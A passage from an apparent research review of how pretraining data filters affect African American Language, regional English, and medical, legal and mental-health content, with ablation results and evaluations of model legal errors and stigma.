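Some of this is due to subject matter, since 29% of Eastern Asian websites were in a low-scoring topic about manufacturing and equipment. But Asia still scored lowest of the continental regions on all four language filters after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and page length. The filters sometimes misclassified English as another language when it contained local names, and they gave low scores to pages that mix languages or repeat the same information in two languages. If a clinic in Chennai describes its services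 in English and Tamil, a filter could remove the whole page, including the English part.

This is likely to happen in current pipelines too. When Lucy and colleagues tested the language filter that FineWeb uses, the bottom 10% of pages scored below 0.68 for English, close to FineWeb's threshold of 0.65. Their test probably understates the loss, because they had already excluded pages that scored 0.5 or less.

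Income seems to matter less between countries than it did between American schools. The researchers found no reliable link between a country's economic output and its scores once they left out China. Region, topic, page length and type of owner together explained between 1% and 18% of the variation in page scores, depending on the filter, so most of the variation has other causes.

English from India, the Philippines and Nigeria is already scarce in training data. In a sample of C4 pages, Dodge and colleagues found that servers in the United States hosted 51%. India hosted only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1% and Nigeria 0.03%, although all three have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so the real gap is probably smaller. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) cites studies in which speakers of South Asian varieties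 of English find that language technology works less reliably for their English.

Lucy and colleagues' data can be used to test the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, though they did not run those tests themselves. *QuRating* (2024), which selects text using a language model's judgments of quality, includes a test on the AboutMe websites. It advises developers to choose text by hand for certain languages and topics, and warns that its ratings do not measure a text's social or literary value.

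### African American Language in open training sets

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar that many African Americans and some other people use. Its speakers can leave out "is", as in "He at home". The team ran the dialect classifier from the C4 study on 12 open training sets, counting two versions of C4 as one, and used samples for the largest.

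| Training set | Documents classified as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino mix (Olmo 2) | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| Olmo mix (Olmo 2) | 0.02% |
| DCLM | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The least filtered collection has the highest share of these documents, and FineWeb-Edu, one of the most heavily filtered, has the lowest. C4's word list cut their number from 447,032 to 280,604. This 37% loss is close to the earlier figure of 42%. But these documents made up only 0.11% of the collection before the list was applied, so the list explains little of their scarcity.

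FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to have had a much larger effect. The share of documents classified as African American Language in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. If it keeps the same percentage of documents, it keeps only around 0.3% of those classified as African American Language.

These counts depend on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American Language, all with training in linguistics, check 1,054 texts from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave at least 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of African American Language could therefore be less than half of what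 the table shows, although the classifier may also miss documents that use the dialect only in places.

The same errors affect the removal rates. Some pages that C4's word list removed may have been song lyrics or lists of rap titles, which often contain swear words. The 42% removal rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the list removes an African American writer's post about an arrest or an illness. FineWeb-Edu's classifier may likewise have removed many lists of names that have little value as training text.

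### How authentic the text is

The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts containing features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. They thought most of those texts were not written by a person at all. Others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media, or from forum users exaggerating it. In an earlier study by the same team, annotators made a similar judgment about 21% of texts that people had written, so some of the 51% may be genuine.

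Song lyrics are also common. About 12% of the C4 documents classified as African American Language shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics, down from nearly 15% before the word list was applied. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but they are a poor guide to how someone would describe a symptom to a doctor or answer a lawyer's question.

The word list also changed which features of the dialect remained. Leaving out "is" was the most common feature before filtering but far less common afterwards. The researchers suggest that filtering could affect speakers differently depending on their region or class.

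### How 16 filters score the dialect

Deas and colleagues then compared the scores that 16 language, toxicity and quality filters gave to documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with White Americans. They drew equal numbers of each from RedPajama-v2. Thirteen of the filters gave lower average scores to African American Language. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because White Mainstream English is common on Wikipedia.

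The result is weaker than the count of 13 suggests. The researchers used documents that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in African American Language, but in C4 the annotators had found the dialect in fewer than a third of such texts. The filters may therefore have been giving lower scores to lists of names. These documents were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters favour longer pages. The researchers compared average scores without applying thresholds, so the test doesn't show what share of documents the filters would keep.

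A second test avoided the first of these problems by using text from known sources. The researchers ran the filters on tweets, hip hop lyrics and interviews with African American speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Filters may therefore score everyday speech in the dialect higher than the first test suggested. But few transcripts of such speech are available online, and Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filter.

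### Sentences that mention gender or origin

Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. In their June 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues ran four harm filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or origin. The table shows how often three of the filters flagged sentences about each group. The fourth, the HateBERT classifier, flagged almost nothing.

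| Group mentioned | C4's word list | Hatebase | Dolma's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% |

According to Stranisci and colleagues, these shares come from a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, not from all sentences about each group. In the earlier test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the same word list removed only 1.6–4.2% of mentions of people. The 76.8% therefore mainly shows that when a filter flags a sentence about transgender people, the word list is usually responsible, not how often filters flag such sentences.

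The rates for different groups may have different denominators. If every sentence had at least one flag, the rates for the four filters would add up to at least 100%. They do for transgender people, but they add up to only 77% for cisgender people, so some of the sentences for cisgender people seem to have had no flag. Leaving out the unflagged sentences would raise the word list's rate for cisgender people to at least 63%, roughly halving the gap with transgender people.

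The rate for Central Americans should also be interpreted cautiously. Three safety models, which check chatbot prompts and replies, marked between 66% and 99% of the same sentences as unsafe, so many of the sentences may be sexual advertising rather than ordinary writing about the region. The other filters do not show a consistent bias against minorities. Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people, and Dolma's classifier flagged both at almost the same rate.

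The two students who judged 500 of the audit's sentences gave the same answer 85% of the time. They would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. They kept 37 sentences because removing them would reduce a group's representation. Stranisci and colleagues consider two annotators enough to show that people often disagree with the filters, but not to show how judgments of harm vary between cultures. The audit covered only English, and judging single sentences leaves out context that could make a page seem better or worse.

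### Courts, policing, illness and care

None of these studies measures how much dialect text the filters remove from writing about law, policing, health or mental health. Deas and colleagues come closest, but they did not sort their documents by topic. They recommend that developers of medical and legal models make sure their sources and filters keep representative African American Language, because its speakers already face unequal treatment in both settings.

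FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.8 billion documents, has 15,907 classified as African American Language. In Wettig and colleagues' experiment, 2.2% of the text left after FineWeb-Edu's filter was about Crime & Law and 14.3% was about Health. If the same shares applied to the 15,907 documents, roughly 350 would be about law and 2,300 about health. Fewer than half of these would be likely to contain the dialect, and only some of the health documents would concern mental health. The real numbers could be lower, since many of the documents may be lyrics or lists.

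The loss could affect how well a model understands what people tell it. In African American Language, "He be driving" means that he drives regularly, not that he is driving now. A model that misses this distinction could misread a witness's statement about someone's habits as a claim that he was driving on a particular night. A patient who writes "I be feeling dizzy" is describing a recurring symptom, which a doctor may investigate differently from a single episode. A model that has seen few examples of this usage might treat "be" as a mistake for "am". Models can also learn the rule from linguistics articles, so they may avoid this error even if they have seen few examples.

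People may also quote insults or swear when they write about police stops, evictions and hospital visits, which already puts their posts at risk of being filtered out. It is unknown whether dialect adds much to the loss. A researcher could test this by comparing posts on the same topic and in the same format, with and without features of the dialect, and counting how many pass each filter. Wettig and colleagues' Corpus-200B has the necessary topic and format labels, but native speakers would have to check the dialect labels.

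A judgment on discrimination against a gay employee or a guide to hormone treatment is likely to contain words on C4's list, but no one has reported what share of such pages the list removes. Lucy and colleagues do not break down their regional results by topic, so the loss of English-language pages on subjects such as Indian tenancy law or psychiatric care in Malaysia is also unmeasured.

### Abusive and stereotyped text

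Some of the text that filters remove is harmful to the groups it seems to represent. Deas and colleagues found that C4's word list removed many texts that their annotators considered stereotyped or inappropriate for a language model to produce. The annotators still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts in African American Language inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyped. Switching off the filter would bring back some genuine writing, but also more stereotyped and inappropriate text.

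The percentages are uncertain because the three annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.19 on whether a text was inappropriate and about zero on whether it was stereotyped. Their agreement was much higher (0.62) on whether a native speaker had written the text, so a filter that looked for authentic writing would be easier to test than one that looked for stereotypes.

Harm filters also miss a lot of degrading text. Stranisci and colleagues describe an advertisement that all four filters passed even though it presents women as sexual entertainment. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, 32 because they objectified people by race, and 14 because they contained hate speech. A developer might therefore need to remove more of the text that filters pass, as well as keep more of what they flag.

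*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that large models cope well with unfiltered text, but this finding concerns overall performance. A model trained on such text could score just as well on average while repeating more stereotypes.

Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text from a community without its consent may increase privacy risks, which would be especially serious for posts about arrests or psychiatric treatment. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in White Mainstream English. For these users, a model needs to understand the dialect but does not have to write in it. Interviews recorded with the speakers' permission would suit that purpose better than lyrics or companies' imitations of the dialect, and developers could add them to the training data without sending them through web filters.

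## Experiments on filtering and medical or legal knowledge

A filter can remove most pages on a subject and do little harm if the remaining pages contain the same facts. Researchers measure the harm with ablations, in which they train otherwise identical models with and without one step of data preparation and compare the results. Several ablations cover medicine. A few cover law, but nearly all of those test added text rather than a filter, and there is very little on mental health.

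### Training without medical text

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford ran the most direct test by deliberately removing medical text. They wanted to find out whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, with and without its medical text. They chose FineWeb-Edu over plain FineWeb for its medical content, and tried to leave neighbouring subjects such as biology intact when filtering.

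Rathi and Radford compared two ways of filtering. Document filtering drops a whole page if a classifier labels it medical. Token filtering scores every token in its context and filters only the medical ones, so a news story about a hospital's finances could lose a sentence about catheters and keep the rest. The researchers tested two versions of token filtering. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text the model reads, but it isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder.

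Removing whole documents discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves many medical passages behind, because medical text is spread thinly across documents. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but only 37% were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier labelled 18% of documents as medical, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the token-level labels.

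To express the damage, the researchers measured each filtered model's loss on medical research articles. They then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

compute slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the model predicted medical articles only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of about 30. The slowdown grew with model size, so larger models did not make up for the missing text.

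These slowdowns sound more extreme than the differences in loss behind them, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute and the exponent is made up for illustration. A 7,000-fold slowdown would then mean a loss about 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown about 19% higher.

The researchers also trained their largest models on multiple-choice questions and then tested them on medical exams. Models trained on filtered text scored near chance on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but did not noticeably change them in other sciences or in non-science subjects.

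Filtering also worsened free-form answers to common health questions. Token filtering cut their correctness by a factor of 10 to 20, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, while document filtering reduced it less. When the researchers asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about low temperatures.

Rathi and Radford excluded psychiatry, mental illness, psychology, wellness, childcare and health policy from their definition of medicine. The filtered models therefore still trained on text about these subjects, and the experiment does not test the effect of removing mental-health text. That text may have influenced some of the models' answers. One model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and another answered a question about an eye disease with general remarks on therapy.

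Quality filters remove much less of any subject than the filter in these experiments, and less consistently. When the researchers flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training. FineWeb-Edu's quality filter kept around 10% of Crime & Law text in Wettig and colleagues' experiment. A model trained on that text will probably lose far less legal knowledge than the researchers' models lost in medicine.

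### Teaching a model to refuse

A model that has read very little about a subject might be bad at recognising questions about it that developers want the model to refuse. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text makes models less toxic but also worse at recognising toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues that including toxic text in pretraining gives a model better internal representations, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later.

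For medicine, Rathi and Radford found the opposite. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests hardly more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

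The researchers suggest that refusing medical questions is easy for a model trained with token filtering because it only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This shortcut does not work for toxic text, which mostly consists of familiar words in an offensive context.

The shortcut also has a drawback within medicine. In a test with small models, those trained with token filtering were much worse than the others at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A developer could teach such a model to refuse every question about medicines, but would have more trouble teaching it to explain what a painkiller does while refusing to name a lethal dose.

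### Extra training on medical pages

In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI ran the reverse experiment and added medical text. It trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of DCLM's dataset. It then trained each of several copies on 80 billion more tokens from a different collection, while reducing the learning rate to zero.

One copy got more of DCLM's general web text. A second got the medical pages that Essential AI selected with its labels, and a third got only those that also pass DCLM's quality filter. The fourth got TheBlueScrubs, an existing set of medical web pages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five tests.

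| Extra training text | MMLU medicine | MedQA | MedMCQA | CareQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's general web text | 31.0 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 26.9 | 70.6 | 37.2 |
| TheBlueScrubs | 25.7 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 25.1 | 69.2 | 35.5 |
| Medical labels | 29.5 | 28.1 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 67.0 | 37.0 |
| Medical labels and DCLM's filter | 39.2 | 30.1 | 32.7 | 31.5 | 68.6 | 40.4 |

The best medical collection beat general web text by 8.2 points on MMLU's medical subjects, where the standard error is about 1.5 points. On PubMedQA it scored 2 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. PubMedQA provides an extract from a research paper and asks a question to be answered yes, no or maybe, so it depends more on reading than on remembered facts. The other four tests are multiple choice, and guessing would score about 25% on them, but even the best of these small models would fail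 a medical exam.

The last two rows come closest to testing a quality filter on medical text. Training on unfiltered medical pages gave no better results on average than training on general web text. With the filter, the MMLU medicine score rose by almost 10 points, even though the filter removed more than half of the medical tokens. This suggests that removing medical pages doesn't always reduce a model's medical knowledge.

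Some of the gain may come from training on the helpful answers that DCLM's classifier favours. Essential AI found that the same filter also raised scores on MMLU's science and engineering subjects, from 29.1% to 34.5%. It added only 0.2 points on MedMCQA. The model used just 80 billion of the 433 billion tokens available, so even without the filter it would not have trained on most of the discarded pages. A developer who intended to use every medical page on the web could get a different result.

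### Why TheBlueScrubs did poorly

With TheBlueScrubs, the model scored close to chance on three of the five tests. Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe the dataset in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*. They trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in 30,000 medical texts and 30,000 others, then ran it on the 627 billion tokens of SlimPajama. They kept texts with a medical probability of at least 0.8, which left 25 billion tokens, or about 4%.

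Essential AI therefore went through the collection more than three times in its 80 billion tokens of training. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the evidence Chen and colleagues cite for Olmix suggests that up to four repetitions do almost no harm. Subject matter could be part of the reason, because texts about cancer make up 29% of the documents and 47% of the tokens, leaving less room for other subjects, including psychiatry.

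The choice of training examples may also have led the classifier to exclude text written by patients. The medical examples were research abstracts, encyclopedia entries and sets of questions and answers. Felipe and colleagues included web text among the non-medical examples because its casual style contrasted with formal medical writing. A classifier trained this way could learn to treat casual writing as non-medical and give a low score to a patient's post about panic attacks. On an outside test set, 99% of the texts their classifier selected were medical, but it missed 15% of the medical texts. The researchers say the dataset includes patient forums but do not report how much of the text comes from them.

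In their own test, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 2 billion of the best tokens. The tuned model averaged 67.9% across ten medical tests, and the untuned one averaged 67.5%. Most of the improvement they report is over a third model, which averaged 64.3% after they tuned it on UMLS, a database of medical terms. Llama 3.1 had already been trained on a huge amount of web text, so the extra pages may have added little new information.

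### An educational filter inside medical journals

In *Biomed-Enriched*, Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025) tested a filter modelled on FineWeb-Edu's within a purely medical collection. They had a Llama model rate 400,000 paragraphs from PubMed Central papers on a scale of 1 to 5 for their value to college students, then used a small classifier to extend the ratings to 133 million paragraphs. They trained two copies of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on 33.6 billion tokens each, one using the complete papers and the other using papers without the paragraphs that scored below 3.

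The filter made almost no difference overall. The average score on nine medical tests was 60.4% after training on the complete papers and 60.3% after training on the filtered ones, compared with 59.1% before the extra training. Scores rose by 1.2 points on MedMCQA and fell by 2.9 points on college medicine.

Even within professional medical writing, educational scores tend to be higher for general knowledge than for particular cases, much like the scores FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives on the open web. Among paragraphs from review articles, 87% got a 4, compared with 57% of those from reports on individual patients. Similarly, 75% of paragraphs on biomedical science got a 4, compared with 44% of those on patient care.

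Touchent and colleagues also repeated the papers on patient care ten times in the training data. The model's score on MMLU's professional medicine questions rose from 59.9% to 64.0%, a gain of only 11 correct answers out of 272. On MedQA, it answered 37 fewer of the 1,273 questions correctly. A version that combined filtering with repeated clinical and French papers had the best average, 61.1%, and matched the unfiltered version with about a third as much training.

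Pretraining on medical papers from the start can make a larger difference. *BioMedLM* (2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on biomedical text that scored 50.3% on MedQA after fine-tuning. GPT-Neo, a general model of the same size, scored 37.7%. The models also differ in other ways, so the training text may not account for the whole gap.

### Added legal text

Experiments that apply a quality filter and then report law scores are hard to find. Studies that mix or filter web text usually report only an overall MMLU score, which doesn't show results for the three law subjects separately. Most of the evidence comes from developers who added legal text to see whether a model got better at law.

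The largest gain appears in NVIDIA's report on its model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). NVIDIA took a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 billion with new legal datasets in the mixture. The new datasets raised the model's average score on more than 100 tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, from 64.6% to 74.7%.

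Some of this data is law, such as US federal and California regulations. NVIDIA also had another model write 5.4 million summaries of judgments. But much of the rest is questions that closely resemble LegalBench tasks, and one dataset has "LegalBench" in its name. Another set tests the rule that a federal court can hear certain disputes only if no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant. NVIDIA generated its questions by filling templates with random names, states and claims.

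A model can get much better at such questions through practice without learning more law. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports only the combined effect, so the regulations' contribution is unknown. Even if the regulations added little to the score, they could matter a great deal to a tenant who needs to know what a rule requires.

Two of the question sets concern terms of service, which FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's filters remove almost entirely. If tests like LegalBench become a common target, developers may pay for model-written questions about a kind of page that their filters discard.

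In research on Chinese law, *PoliLegalLM* (2026) separates the effects of pretraining and later training by comparing a base model, a version fine-tuned on legal tasks, and a version trained on legal text before the same fine-tuning.

| Training | LawBench | LexEval | LexEval, memory questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.0 | 55.0 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.6 | 57.4 | 51.0 |
| Legal pretraining, then fine-tuning | 60.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |

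Legal pretraining added only 0.3 points on LawBench and 2.1 on LexEval. On the memory questions, fine-tuning alone did not help, while the extra pretraining added nearly 4 points. This is consistent with models learning facts in pretraining and learning how to use them in fine-tuning. If so, a filter that removed statutes might harm a model's recall of the law more than its reasoning about a clause the user has pasted in.

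Later training can also produce large gains by itself. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the average LegalBench score of Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's general model, from 73.5% to 82.6%. This gain is nearly as large as the one from NVIDIA's legal datasets, though the two studies may not have used the same tasks.

*LegalMidm* (2026) reports that continuing a Korean model's pretraining on a mixture of legal and general text gave better results on most legal tasks than using legal text alone. In *LAMUS* (2026), a general Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat specialised legal models at classifying sentences from US judgments. The researchers think its varied training text helped, although differences in the models' size or age could also explain the result. Text on other subjects evidently helps with law, so the share of legal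 pages in the training data is only a rough guide to how well a model will do on legal tasks.

### Psychology and mental-health tests

For mental health, even the tests have often been missing. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *HealthBench-Psych* that general health benchmarks do not always report each specialty separately. They searched HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, had clinicians check the results, and found 610 conversations about mental health (12.2%). A model could therefore score 25 points lower on every mental-health conversation and lose only about 3 points overall.

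Flathers and colleagues used their subset to compare 20 finished models, and the best ones were statistically tied. Such a comparison can't isolate the effect of a filter because finished models differ in too many other ways.

*ProMind-LLM* (2025) describes further pretraining on about 100,000 professional articles on mental-health subjects such as depression, anxiety and substance abuse. The articles totaled 80 million tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu. Earlier mental-health models, including MentalBERT, were trained on Reddit posts instead, according to *MHQA* (2025). *Psyche-R1* (2025) reports much better scores on a psychology exam after fine-tuning on exam-style questions and empathetic dialogues, but fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so the improvement does not measure what pretraining contributes.

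Professional articles are among the text an educational filter is most likely to keep, and Reddit posts are among the text it is most likely to remove. A useful ablation would train one copy of a model on articles and another on the same amount of Reddit posts, then test both on exam questions and conversations. *MHQA* provides 2,475 expert-checked mental-health questions, and HealthBench-Psych provides the conversations. The articles might help more with the exam questions and the posts with the conversations, but no published result seems to settle whether they do.

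### When compute is plentiful

Most of these experiments used small models that had more text available than they could train on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* examines the opposite case, with plentiful compute and limited text. Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University drew a random pool of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

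| Filter | Share of the pool left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words per page | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM (RefinedWeb, then duplicate removal and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text many times if that helped, and measured average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of model-written texts. The smallest model did better with most of the filters than without filtering, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered pool eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered versions. This was true even on text from FineWeb-Edu, which is itself strictly filtered.

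The researchers then tried to make the pool worse by adding web pages with their words in random order, sometimes several times as much text as the pool already held. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a scrambled sentence about Paris still links "France" with "Paris". If so, a patient's misspelled post should also be somewhat useful to a large model.

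The compute needed for the unfiltered pool to overtake RefinedWeb grows quickly with the amount of text. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. The researchers project that a crawl of 240 trillion tokens would require around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. Filtering should therefore stay useful for a while.

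This helps explain why DCLM's filter improved Essential AI's medical results. When 80 billion training tokens are chosen from 433 billion, each poor page takes the place of a better one. This is also consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. They removed a whole subject, which leaves even a large model with nothing to learn it from, while an ordinary filter removes the worse pages on every subject.

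Mohri and colleagues did not test law or mental health. They expect pages that state the wrong answer convincingly to be harmful at any scale. To see how common such pages are, they searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions in four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini classify them. For each question on medical genetics, they found on average 2.8 pages that supported the right answer and 0.23 that contradicted it. Medical genetics is a specialised subject that attracts few amateurs, so the balance could be worse for antidepressants or vaccines.

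Law is harder still, because a notice period that is correct in Ohio may be wrong in Texas, and last year's may be wrong in both. Mohri and colleagues offer a simple model of when a filter helps in such cases. If a fraction *P* of the relevant text gives the right answer, the model's chance of giving it after filtering is

*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which the filter keeps wrong pages divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. The filter helps only if *r* is below 1.

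Suppose 80% of the pages about a notice period give the right figure, many of them statutes and official notices, while the outdated figure remains in popular explainers. If a quality filter keeps 10% of the right pages and 20% of the wrong ones, *r* is 2 and the chance of a right answer falls from 80% to 67%. If those rates are swapped, the chance rises to 89%. Quality classifiers do not check whether a law is still in force, so *r* could be above or below 1.

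## Errors about law and mental health, and how far filtering explains them

Unlike ablations, most tests of legal and mental-health answers use finished models, many of them commercial ones whose training data are secret. These tests show where models do badly, but a wrong answer can have several causes. A filter may have removed the relevant text, or the web may never have contained much of it. Fine-tuning, safety rules and web search also affect the answers.

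### Legal errors by court and city

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how well models knew US federal case law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of court and asked questions such as who wrote the opinion and whether the court upheld the earlier decision. On questions with a recorded answer, GPT-4 gave false information 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

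Errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for district courts, where most federal cases begin. Among Supreme Court cases, most of the models made far fewer errors on the most-cited tenth. They did best on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest.

Scarcity explains these patterns better than filtering does. Judgments from different courts are much alike in the features that layout rules and quality classifiers measure, so filters probably remove them at similar rates. A famous case also appears in news articles, lessons and later judgments, so a model has many more chances to learn about it. Filtering could still widen the gap, because an educational classifier probably favours lessons on landmark cases. Neither explanation fits the D.C. Circuit result well. The models did worst on that court among the federal appeal courts, although it is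 usually considered the most influential.

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' legal errors across Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The study turned 100 Reddit posts from people seeking legal advice into short scenarios and set each one in all three cities. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had to answer the question, cite a law and summarise it. Two lawyers compared the summaries with the actual laws. The table shows the share of responses with an error, averaged over the three models.

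| Subject | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| All subjects | 45% | 55% | 61% |

These figures include minor errors, such as citing the wrong subsection. The rates for major errors alone were 24% for Los Angeles, 37% for London and 46% for Sydney. When they made errors, the models usually cited a real law but got its contents or section number wrong. They almost never invented a law.

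Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions have more web pages about their laws. Population can't be the whole explanation, because English law covers more people than Californian law. How laws are organised may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, so each English law may get less discussion online.

Housing had the highest error rate in all three cities. Filtering could contribute, since the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers both remove more than 90% of Home & Hobbies, the topic that includes renting. But tenancy law also has many exact deadlines and local exceptions, which would make it hard to learn even from unfiltered text.

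### Colombian and Japanese law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 15 models, tested without web access on 1,042 questions checked by legal experts. On multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.5% right, Claude Opus 4.5 86.9% and GPT-5.4 85.9%, while the weakest model got 57.7%.

Written answers were much worse. No model averaged more than 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures agreement with an expert's answer. An answer can lose points for leaving something out, so the score is not the share of answers that were correct. A legal team read a sample of the answers and considered 41.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer.

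The models were particularly weak at citing sources. Of the laws and rulings they cited, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for an NVIDIA model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, but the legal team found that it graded its own answers more harshly than most others.

Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for a single exact fact, either the judge who wrote a ruling or the article of a 2022 law on conciliation that contains a given rule. A model probably needs to see such facts many times to remember them. Duplicate removal and layout rules could make it see them less often, but so could the small amount of Colombian legal text online. The model's training may also have ended before the newest rulings were published.

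When several models missed a multiple-choice question, they usually chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model. Shared web text, similar filters, or a wrong option that sounds plausible could cause this.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the precedents cited in models' answers were invented or misdescribed, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. This suggests that layout rules are not the main cause of legal errors, because they damage statutes more than judgments. Some of the gap may come from the test, because one of the prompting methods seems to have supplied the text of the relevant laws.

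Web search can supply a statute that a model never learned, but it can also introduce errors. Manrique and colleagues cite an earlier US study in which commercial legal research tools answered incorrectly 17–33% of the time even though they retrieved documents first. A chatbot with search that gives a wrong answer may have found the wrong page or misread the right one, so the error is even weaker evidence about its training data.

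### Stigma and replies to people in crisis

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave five models short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or only everyday troubles. They then asked each model questions from a survey of the American public, such as whether it would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75% of the time. None of the models showed stigma towards people with everyday troubles.

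Moore and colleagues also wrote ten messages that suggested symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. In one, a user says they have lost their job and asks for the tallest bridges in New York. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. When the messages suggested delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately about 45% of the time.

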